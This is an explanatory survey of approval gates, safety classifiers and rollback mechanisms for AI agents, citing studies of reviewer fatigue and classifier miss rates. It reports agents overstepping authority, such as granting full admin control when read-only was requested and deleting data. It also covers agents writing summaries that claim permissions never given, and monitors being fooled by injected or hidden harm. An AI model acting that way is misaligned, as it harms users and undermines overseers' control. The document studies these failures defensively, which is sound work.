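When a response goes missing, the ledger has to keep the amount reserved, as AID-Guard does with approvals. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a controller that instead returns the money to the budget, where another agent may spend it before the original payment goes through. But keeping money reserved means a few unresolved payments can use up the budget and delay legitimate refunds.

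Reservations are also less efficient when nobody knows the cost in advance. A refund has a fixed amount, but the price of a call to an AI model depends partly on how much the model writes. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost to be safe.

### Patterns that no single run shows

Some violations don't appear even in a complete record of the agent's actions. Pandey and colleagues describe an assistant that may tell others when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers one free slot when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting and a different one when it is a confidential interview. Each offer is permitted, but anyone who knows the pattern can tell when the user has an interview.

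The paper proves that a monitor that looks at one run at a time will miss every violation of this kind unless it sometimes raises false alarms. Either offer could have come from an assistant that ignored the reason for the appointment, so a monitor that flagged it would sometimes flag innocent behavior.

In an illustrative test, nine language models judged the assistant's actions one step at a time, in 30 trials per model. Eight models never blocked anything, and the ninth blocked an action in three trials, close to its rate on harmless runs. When shown both runs side by side, eight models recognized the violation every time, and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17 of 30 trials.

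It isn't clear that agents often behave this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such leak in 80 trials. Where the risk matters, a company can compare runs afterwards, or it can generate the offer using only the free and busy times. The second option prevents the leak because the software making the offer never receives the reason for an appointment.

### Trusting whoever writes the summary

A reviewer who relies on a consequence statement trusts whatever produced it. A wrong but confidently worded statement could make the reviewer less careful than a plain prompt would. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* raises this objection to its own design.

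The agent is a poor choice to write the summary, because hostile text that has misled it can also shape what it writes. Agents can also make this kind of mistake without an attacker. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studied the notes that agents write for themselves when they condense a long task history. Some notes recorded permissions that did not appear in the history. These errors were uncommon, but a single false permission could be enough to get a harmful action approved. In a comparison of 1,920 pairs of runs, seven summaries had this fault under one system prompt and four under another.

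The ledger's statements come from the recorder and tracker instead. To answer the objection, the researchers require every claim to link to events the reviewer can inspect, and the ledger to show any gaps in the evidence. A reviewer can then detect a false claim by following the link, provided that the recorder is honest. The researchers haven't tested whether reviewers would follow the links, and they call for a study that deliberately shows people wrong or incomplete summaries.

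In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people often accepted an agent's wrong result because the steps leading to it seemed reasonable. Participants recognized wrong results 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% of the time with a display focused on the outcome. These percentages are rough because the study was small and didn't balance the tasks between displays, but they suggest that seeing an agent's steps can reassure people without helping them find the error.

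Links also can't reveal what a summary leaves out. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance application with five facts that matter to the decision, including a past loss marked "under investigation". One program condenses the file and keeps the $180,000 loss but drops the note about the investigation. Only one of the five facts reaches the underwriter, who approves an application that should have gone for further review. Every remaining statement is true and would pass a check against its source. To catch the omission, someone has to reread the original application, which takes much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

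## How many approvals people can review well

Checking a summary against its source is practical for one insurance application but not for two hundred a day. Every gate that ends in a question to a person has this problem, so it has to choose which calls are worth asking about. A simple rule is to ask when

$$p \times L \times c > A$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the call does harm, $L$ is the loss if it does, and $c$ is the catch rate, the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful call when asked. $A$ is the loss from asking, which includes the reviewer's time, the delay, and the work lost when the reviewer refuses a harmless call.

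Suppose deleting the 412 accounts has a 2% chance of being a mistake, the mistake would cost $10,000, and the office manager would catch it half the time. Asking then prevents an average loss of $100, which justifies five minutes of the manager's time. A query that only counts customers has almost no chance of causing harm, so asking about it has almost no benefit. Nobody knows these numbers exactly, but rough guesses are enough when the benefit of asking is much larger or smaller than the cost of the manager's time.

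Under this rule, the agent doesn't ask for approval if the reviewer would never catch the mistake, however large the loss. Skipping the prompt is right, because a prompt that nobody reads offers no protection, but the call then needs a different safeguard, such as an outright block.

The catch rate also depends on how many other prompts the reviewer gets. If each prompt makes the reviewer a little less attentive to later ones, a needless prompt has a second cost, and the gate should ask only when

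$$p \times L \times c > A + \delta F$$

where $\delta$ is the drop in the catch rate that this prompt causes, and $F$ is the sum of $p \times L$ over the calls the reviewer has yet to see.

### How often people click yes

A reviewer who has answered many routine prompts may start approving them without reading them, a habit called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports 93%.

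A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 of 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 97. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do refuse some requests. But people can reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job differently, and they are less likely to reject a single command for that reason.

The settings people choose are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome, and too many prompts can lead people to stop reviewing actions altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had run Claude Code with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, lists weak user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports. In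 80 of those 105, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files.

### The experiment with a planted command

Testing whether people notice dangerous commands requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

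Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, the second model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports how often each caught a command that the other let through, and the remaining two numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
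|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both a person and the classifier, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' rate fell by an average of roughly a quarter of a percentage point per prompt. If expected losses from the remaining calls are $1,000, one unnecessary prompt adds about $2.50 in expected losses, and fifty add $125.

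The experiment shows that many people will approve a visibly dangerous command in the middle of a long task, which approval rates alone couldn't show. It tells us less about how often people would do so with their own code or data at risk. The testers had neither at risk, which may have made them careless, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The fall over a session may partly reflect which testers reached fifty prompts, since they could be the ones who clicked fastest.

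Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier stopped in this experiment, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The danger was also clear from reading the commands, unlike in the customer deletion. The experiment had no group that saw fewer or better prompts, so it can't show how much either change would help.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because the comparison leaves out sessions the safety systems didn't flag.

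Catch rates are much higher under other conditions. The volunteers who tested the Cumulative Consent Ledger refused 45% to 76% of unsafe requests, but the test was short and half of the requests were unsafe. People probably look harder when unsafe requests are that common than when they are one in fifty.

### One destructive call in a hundred

Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, one of which is destructive and equally likely to come at any point. Assume the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands during the first 50 approval prompts and 5% after that, in line with Anthropic's figures. If every call requires approval, the reviewer has an 11% chance of catching the destructive one.

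| Calls that prompt | Chance that the destructive call prompts | Chance that the reviewer then stops it | Chance of preventing the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| Five, always including the destructive one | 100% | 17% | 17% |
| Five, including the destructive one half the time | 50% | 17% | 8.5% |

Removing 95 prompts makes preventing the harm about one and a half times as likely, but the harm still happens five times out of six. The improvement also depends on choosing the right five calls. If the gate includes the destructive call less than about 65% of the time, the company would do better to prompt for every call, leaving aside the reviewer's time.

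The reviewer can use that time to read better prompts. At the ledger volunteers' median speeds, judging 100 short descriptions of actions takes 27 minutes, while judging five stated consequences with their evidence takes less than three. Nobody will read 100 full accounts of effects in a session, but a person might read five.

### How many prompts irreversible effects would cause

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. A gate that flagged exactly those actions would produce an average of 0.8 approval prompts per 100-call session, or about eight in a day of 1,000 calls. That is well below the number at which Anthropic's testers stopped paying attention.

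The 0.8% comes from 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic sampled at random from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Anthropic used Claude to classify each call from its context, including the system prompt and the conversation so far. Anthropic checked the method against internal data where it could, but its researchers could not read the sampled calls because of privacy rules.

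The sample counts calls rather than sessions or companies, so an agent that edits files hundreds of times counts for far more than one that sends two emails. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where most changes are easy to undo, but an agent that answers customers' emails could well make an irreversible call in every conversation. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests with no real effect. Anthropic also couldn't see how separate calls might together have an irreversible effect. The data date from late 2025 and early 2026, before agents took on much of their current work.

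A real gate would raise more prompts than this because it would sometimes misclassify harmless calls as irreversible. If it caught all eight irreversible calls in a day of 1,000 and wrongly stopped 2% of the other 992, the reviewer would get about 28 prompts, about 20 of them for harmless calls. When irreversible calls are this rare, the number of prompts depends mostly on how often the gate stops harmless ones.

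### Checks that save time

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) study the related question of how often an agent should stop during a long task so the user can confirm that everything is right so far. In a preliminary study, seven of eight participants disliked checking only at the end, because one early mistake could spoil everything after it. But one also said that checking every step would be more work than doing the task themselves.

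Their model chooses the checkpoints that minimize the user's total time. From one check to the next, the expected time is

$$t_{\text{confirm}} + \sum_m P(m)\left(t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + t_{\text{redo}}\right)$$

plus the expected time for the rest of the task. $P(m)$ is the chance that the agent's first mistake since the last check came at step $m$. The four times are for looking at the result, finding the mistake, explaining it, and waiting while the agent redoes the work. Finding and redoing take longer when the mistake lies further back. The model works backward from the final step to find the best schedule, and it puts more checks where the agent is less reliable. In one five-step example, the first two steps each succeed 70% of the time and the others 85% to 90%. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the best remaining checks come after steps 2, 3 and 5.

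In a test with 48 people and three simulated tasks, this schedule of checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds compared with one check at the end, and 39 participants preferred it. It reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to review.

The model treats checking as a way to save work, while an approval gate is meant to prevent harm. It assumes that users recognize every mistake they check for, which means a catch rate of 100% in the rule above. Even in the preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing mistake in 5 of 40 trials. The model also assumes that the agent can redo the work, so the worst outcome is lost time. If step 4 deletes the invoices and the best checkpoint comes after step 5, the user finds the mistake quickly but cannot undo the deletion.

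Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions as future work. The two approaches work well together, since the model can schedule reviews of recoverable work while a separate gate holds each irreversible call for approval before it runs. As agents make fewer mistakes, both kinds of check should become rarer, but checks on irreversible calls should decline more slowly because even a small chance of harm can justify asking when the loss would be large.

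### Whether effect classes reduce prompts

Approval by effect might lead to fewer approval requests than approval by tool name. Waghmare and Sufi tested this for their R0 to R4 classes by replaying 2,158 recorded runs from two standard agent benchmarks, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these runs, 949 contained a planted attack and 1,209 were benign. For each recorded call, they worked out whether a gate would have required approval.

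Their gate tracks the session. Once the agent has read any data, the gate moves every later call that could send data outside to R4, unless all the destinations are on an approved list. They compared it with a read/write rule, which requires approval for changes but not for reads, and with a rule that requires approval only for high-severity actions. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and they could trace the harm to a particular action in 29 of them.

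| Gate | Harmful actions it would have stopped to ask about | Prompts in the benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Read/write rule | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session-aware effect gate | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| The same gate, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

The effect gate covered 11 more harmful actions than the read/write rule but required nine more prompts, which is a good tradeoff. The whole gain depends on treating web visits as possible disclosures, since a web address can carry data out. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reads, the gate covered the same 18 actions as the read/write rule. A company could add web visits to a read/write rule and might get much of the same benefit without sorting actions into classes.

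The gate prompted for approval on about 22% of the 8,761 calls in the benign runs, far more than 0.8%. Part of the difference arises because these tests include many tasks such as changing a booking. The gate also prompts for approval of R2 and R3 effects, which somebody can often repair. Saving copies of files made some changes count as restorable, but this removed only one benign prompt.

No person took part in the replay, so "29 of 29" means only that a prompt would have appeared. If reviewers caught 13.6% of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's experiment, they would stop about four of the 29.

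Better predictions of effects can even add prompts. In a study of approval records, Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that required another approval whenever a project's files revealed an attached script, an extra effect or a warning. The rule required one in 17 of 18 cases. In nine of the 17 workflows that ran, the command had no kinds of effect beyond those its name implied, so the extra approval prompt gave the reviewer no new information. A looser rule, which ignored attached scripts unless they added an effect or triggered a warning, required another approval in only 7 of 18 cases. But it required none in two of the seven workflows where the command alone had not revealed an effect. Zhang and colleagues tried the looser rule only after they had the results, so it may do worse on new cases.

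People can also write the rules themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another left the decisions to an automatic reviewer. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of effect: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

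The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points less than automatic review did (3 to 26). Both intervals are wide, but neither includes zero. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent setting them.

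Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most had settled little in advance. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, and a person had approved 133 of them. This counts against the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful, but doesn't refute it, because the three designs differed in several ways and 18 prompts may be too few to cause fatigue. Some participants may also have been happy with an extra action that Yan counted as overreach. But telling people "this will spend money" evidently isn't enough to make them check whether they asked for the purchase.

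### When software catches more than people

If a classifier stops 89% of dangerous commands and people stop 13.6%, the obvious choice is to let the classifier decide. Anthropic did this in August by making auto mode the default on several plans, and by November auto mode was also the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, and the tools' output, which might contain hostile text. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. A second stage reasons through only the calls that the first one flagged. Anthropic tested an early version on three sets of calls:

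| | Harmless calls blocked, from 10,000 real calls | Real unauthorized actions missed, from 52 | Simulated data leaks missed, from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the classifier bearable to use but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

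Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that designed attacks against it, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to mislead three Claude models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, on average, against Anthropic's latest models with no extra safeguards.

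In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't make people safe. But Willison asks for more independent confirmation, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from following a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions that include running a malicious program.

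Independent tests have found much higher miss rates on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its limits, such as which files to clean up, weren't. Actions that exceeded the user's authority got through 81.0% of the time, partly because auto mode doesn't send edits inside the project folder to the classifier. Of the actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues don't dispute Anthropic's figure of 17% and attribute the gap to the difference in tasks.

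*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with another company's model as the classifier, so its results reflect the design more than the product. On one set of coding tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% of cases with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval at all. When the researchers hid the harm inside a program the user had asked the agent to run, the rates were 62.7% and 71.6%. The request and the command looked innocent, so the classifier had little evidence of the harm.

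Their own system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, with the network off, and gives the reviewing model a short report of what happened. In one case, the command `make migrate` updated a database but also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, but the reviewing model blocked it after the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

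With these reports, harm fell to 6.7% on the first set of tasks and 7.8% on the hidden-harm set. Each hidden-harm task also had a harmless twin with the same request and command, and the system blocked 1.0% of these twins. When the reviewing model had only a prediction of the effects, it prevented at least as much harm but blocked 61.8% of the twins. Observing effects therefore helps mainly by showing which calls are safe. Similar tests on people would be useful, since testers in the planted-command experiment saw only the command.

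### Consent and responsibility

Catching mistakes is one reason to ask people for approval. Another is that only the manager can agree to losing the invoices, even though a classifier can estimate what the manager would say.

A click on the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon is poor evidence of consent. If a company knows that its reviewers stop about one dangerous command in seven, it shouldn't treat their approvals as proof that it was careful. It also isn't fair to blame the employee who clicked when the company designed a job that few people can do well. Asking fewer, clearer questions would make each approval better evidence of consent, even if reviewers caught no more dangerous commands.

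Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require approval for every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but its data show people supervising in other ways. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong.

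Watching a program works when it is drifting in the wrong direction, but it wouldn't have saved PocketOS, whose database disappeared in nine seconds. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and warns in its engineering article that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review there. This advice depends on reviewers being careful, which a company can't take for granted.

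### Dividing the decisions between software and people

A natural compromise is to let the classifier review every call and ask a person about the ones it blocks. Suppose ten of 10,000 calls are harmful. At the rates Anthropic reports, the classifier would block about nine of them, along with 40 harmless calls. Nearly one in five of the calls the person reviewed would then be harmful, compared with one in a thousand if they reviewed every call.

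Reviewers can also approve harmful calls that the classifier flagged. If they approved flagged calls as readily as Anthropic's testers approved the planted commands, seven or eight of the nine harmful ones would go ahead. People might do better when they know that the classifier has flagged a call, but neither of Anthropic's articles tests this.

Clear cases should therefore have no approve button. Anthropic's classifier, for example, is designed never to allow sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do it anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which takes more thought than a click. In another clear case, inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing and the agent tried to grant full administrative control. The software could detect this mismatch without human judgment.

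People are most useful as reviewers when the missing fact is one only they know. Anthropic describes a user who said "cancel my job" and an agent that looked through the running jobs and tried to delete the one with the closest name. Analyzing the command can't establish which job the user meant, but the user can answer immediately. For the customer deletion, software should find the 412 accounts and the invoices, and the manager should decide whether the company can do without them.

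A company can't send every uncertain call to a person. The classifier's first stage flags 8.5% of harmless calls, so asking about everything it flags would cause about 85 needless prompts in a day of 1,000 calls. The company could instead decide how many questions its reviewers can answer carefully, then ask only about the calls where asking prevents the largest expected loss. The harness should refuse the remaining uncertain calls or run them somewhere they can do no damage.

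The number of approvals people can review well will differ between workplaces, but a company can measure it. Like Anthropic, it can replace the text of an approval prompt with a dangerous request that will never run, and count how many of these its reviewers refuse. It should do this sparingly, because each test uses up some of the reviewers' attention.

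## Making actions recoverable instead of asking

A company can also make an action reversible, which limits the damage from mistakes without taking up reviewers' attention. In the earlier example, asking about the customer deletion prevented an average loss of $100, because a mistake would cost $10,000. If a tested backup cuts that cost to $200 of staff time, asking prevents an average loss of only $2, which doesn't justify five minutes of the manager's time.

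The table applies Waghmare and Sufi's classes to six such changes. The examples are invented.

| Change | Example | Class before | Class after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a copy first | Overwriting a private file | R4 | R1 while the copy lasts |
| Delete after a waiting period | Deleting a storage volume | R4 | R1 during the period, R4 when it ends |
| Write a draft | Emailing a customer | R4 | R1 for the draft, R4 for sending it |
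| Delay sending | Emailing a supplier | R4 | R1 during the delay, R4 when it ends |
| Work in a test environment | Changing a database's structure | R4 | R0 on a disposable copy; the live change keeps its own class |
| Approve a spending limit in advance | Placing orders that the shop lets customers cancel | R2 | R2, without a question for each order |

Drafts, delays and waiting periods postpone the irreversible step instead of removing it. A spending limit caps the total loss but doesn't make any action easier to undo. Waghmare and Sufi allow it only for R2, where a known repair exists.

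Another difference between a delay and a prompt is that a delayed email goes out if nobody responds, while an email that needs approval stays unsent. A one-hour delay therefore gives no protection if the office manager who would have to cancel the email is on vacation.

A waiting period of length $W$ helps only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{restore}} < W$$

where $t_{\text{notice}}$ is the time until somebody notices the mistake and $t_{\text{restore}}$ is the time needed to reverse it. In the public reports of file damage and leaks that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected, 83% of users whose awareness was known noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. Reports come mostly from people who noticed something, so the true share of late discoveries is probably higher. A sensible period lasts until the next time somebody would use the data. For customer accounts, that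 might be the monthly billing run, which a 48-hour window would usually miss.

### Holding file changes back

The same paper describes YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes in a separate area. The agent works as if its changes were real, but the user's files stay as they were until the user accepts the changes, which the agent can't do itself. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot.

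In a test of YoloFS, Claude Code attempted 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the damage went through in ten tasks, and in the other the agent asked the user first. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it treated the damage as part of the task, such as when a deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original. The user's real files were still intact, but would stay that way only if the user caught the problem in the final review. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a missing file easy to spot.

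On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and nearly every task succeeded either way. Codex, with its sandbox, also needed 0.4. The YoloFS count excludes the final review, so part of the reduction comes from moving decisions to the end. This is still an improvement because the user judges a list of actual changes instead of a series of commands.

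### How an undo can erase a colleague's work

Suppose a file gives a delivery time of three days and a return period of 30 days. An agent wrongly changes the delivery time to five days, and a colleague then extends the return period to 60. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's change returns the file exactly to its starting state, which corrects the delivery time but also undoes the colleague's extension.

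Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit:

- Whole-file restoration puts the saved copy back whatever has happened since.
- Guarded restoration does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit.
- A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, then tries to remove the agent's changes and keep everyone else's.

They used four versions of a text file, which differed in their characters and line endings, and put each through four situations with each method. That gave 48 observations. All four versions behaved alike in every combination:

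| Situation | Whole-file restoration | Guarded restoration | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file afterwards | Restored the original | Restored the original | Restored the original |
| Somebody edited a different paragraph | Erased the later edit | Left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one |
| Somebody edited the same line | Erased the later edit | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
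| The software couldn't save a copy | Withheld the agent's edit | Withheld the agent's edit | Withheld the agent's edit |

In the delivery example, the merge would give three days and 60 days, which is what everyone wants. When two edits overlap, no program can work out which words to keep, so a person has to decide. The experiment is small and covers only plain text, with edits made one after another, so it can't show how often colleagues' edits overlap.

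The same precaution works in a database. Waghmare and Sufi saved the old values before an agent's update, then reversed the update only where the agent's values were still in place. This restored the row the agent had changed, even when somebody had since edited another row. If they had edited the same row, the undo left the newer value in place.

Held changes need a similar check before they take effect. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a workspace, shared by agents and people, that records a fingerprint of the file each proposed edit started from. If the accepted file no longer matches the fingerprint, the edit stays on hold until the agent or a reviewer reconciles the two versions.

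### What a company must prove before dropping the prompt

The table turns Waghmare and Sufi's requirements for a restorable action into checks that a company could run.

| Claim | Evidence for it | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| The copy exists and is complete | The harness confirms it just before the call | The copy includes the accounts but not the invoices |
| Somebody can restore it | A rehearsal on a spare system | The database's structure has changed since the copy |
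| The acting party has the right to restore it | A rehearsal with the same account and permissions | Only the hosting company can open the backup |
| Nothing has left the organization | A record of outgoing messages, or a block on them | The database emails each customer automatically |
| The undo spares later work | A rehearsal that includes a later edit | The procedure replaces the whole database |

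Claude Code's automatic copies show why backups need to be checked for gaps. Before each user prompt, the software saves the files that Claude has edited, and the user can rewind to that point. But according to Anthropic's documentation, this covers only edits made with Claude's file-editing tools. If the agent deletes a file with a shell command, rewinding doesn't bring it back. Rewinding also doesn't undo most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts. By default, Claude Code deletes a session's copies about 30 days after it last saved one. Anthropic recommends also using version control, such as Git.

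The copy must also be out of the agent's reach. The YoloFS paper points out that Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete or overwrite. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database. A company should keep at least one copy that the agent's passwords can't open.

Rehearsing an undo matters because a plausible one may not work. *POLAR* describes the undo steps behind its score as a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will succeed. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that modify themselves, recommends making rollback a tested procedure. Its recovery package can include matching tool versions and steps for converting old data, since a copy alone may not work with the current system.

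Saving a copy lets an agent skip the approval prompt only for effects that the copy can reverse. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a copy of a private file doesn't remove the need for approval of a payment, a change to another file, a change of access rights or an automatic process that the edit sets off. The log must identify the copy that each decision relied on, so that somebody can find the copy later.

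Dropping the prompt also removes a chance to notice an attack. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs, 15 of 59 additions to files qualified for a saved copy, and all 15 files could be restored exactly. Fourteen of those additions came from runs with a planted attack. The gate still caught every traceable harmful action, so the missing prompts caused no measurable harm there. But a saved copy only helps once someone learns that they need it, so the default rule for R1 is to notify someone afterwards.

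### Whether agents can repair the damage themselves

If agents reliably repaired their own mistakes, companies would need fewer of these precautions. UndoBench, the benchmark by Sah and colleagues, tests whether an agent can finish a job without causing a duplicate after an external fault, usually a lost confirmation. This is narrower than the benchmark's name suggests, because the agent hasn't made a mistake that it needs to repair.

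UndoBench has 36 jobs in eight business areas, of which the researchers kept 12 for the main test. Each trial pairs a run without a fault with an otherwise identical run that has one. If $C_i$ is 1 when the agent succeeds without the fault in pair $i$, and $F_i$ is 1 when it succeeds with the fault, the recovery rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i C_i F_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

The recovery rate counts only pairs of runs in which the agent could do the task without a fault. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of 2,880 fault-free runs, but their recovery rate was 46.7%. When the software simply retried, 53.3% of the runs with a fault produced a duplicate effect. Using larger commercial models didn't solve the problem. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 81.0% of fault-free runs and recovered in 21.1% of the matching runs with a fault.

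Recovery rates depended heavily on when the fault occurred. The table gives the rates for two commercial models on four jobs that Sah and colleagues could interrupt at three points.

| What the software did after the fault | Fault before the change | Fault halfway through | Fault after the change, before the confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried again | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Tried again with an idempotency key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
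| Checked what had happened, then tried again if necessary | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Checking first helped greatly when the change was already complete, but when the change had been interrupted halfway through, checking rescued only one of the four jobs. On a Git job, for example, the interrupted command had left a lock file, and nothing in the procedure removed it.

Changing the services helped most. When every service recognized repeated requests, the commercial models' recovery rate on the 12 jobs rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates. These results support building recovery into services, but UndoBench's benchmark-wide tests didn't measure how well saved copies or compensating actions work.

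For *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 real mistakes, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, from ten models' attempts at tasks. They restored the situation just after each mistake and had twelve models take over, mostly after a mistake by another model. To recover completely, a model had to fix the mistake and finish the task without doing other damage. If there was a user, it also had to tell them about the mistake.

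| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol, the best model | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| A notice that an earlier action was a mistake | 15% | 2% |
| The location of the mistake | 16% | 2% |
| A description of the mistake and a repair plan | 27% | 5% |

These rates include 15 mistakes that nobody could have fixed and 57 for which the researchers found no fix. Where they had demonstrated a fix, the best model still completed only 54% of recoveries with a plan, in the two test environments where it ran. In one environment, 40 of the 84 runs that finished the task left the mistake in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

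The timing of these mistakes also favors saving a copy beforehand. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 histories step by step and, for nine mistakes, could pinpoint when repair became impossible. In all nine, the mistaken action itself made repair impossible, so even a review immediately afterward would have come too late.

An attempted repair can also make things worse. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined cases in which an agent's code failed after making some of its changes and the agent then carried on. In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, the agent's next actions caused further harm. The agent repeated an earlier effect in 20 of these cases, destroyed the user's existing data, such as the contents of a shopping cart, in four, and made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product, in six. Most of the cases came from older or smaller models and a simulated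 shop, so current agents may do better. Some of the new errors might have happened without the failure.

Calls that repair damage need the same gate as any other call. Trofimov and Novikov warn that a record of what the failed code did is evidence, not permission to delete everything it lists. It is safer for the harness to run an undo procedure written and tested in advance than to let the agent improvise one.

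Agreeing on the repair procedure in advance also settles what counts as a good repair. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, collected 1,130 comparisons of repair plans and found that people generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. But when two people judged the same pair of plans, their agreement was only slightly better than chance.

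### What a copy can't bring back

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks before an agent opens a protected file such as a login key, even though it holds back changes to files without asking. Rewinding a conversation doesn't undo the agent's effects on the outside world either. Zhai and colleagues note that software can always roll back what an agent has in its context, but can only partly roll back what the agent has done to the world. After a rewind, an agent may send an email again because its history no longer includes the first one.

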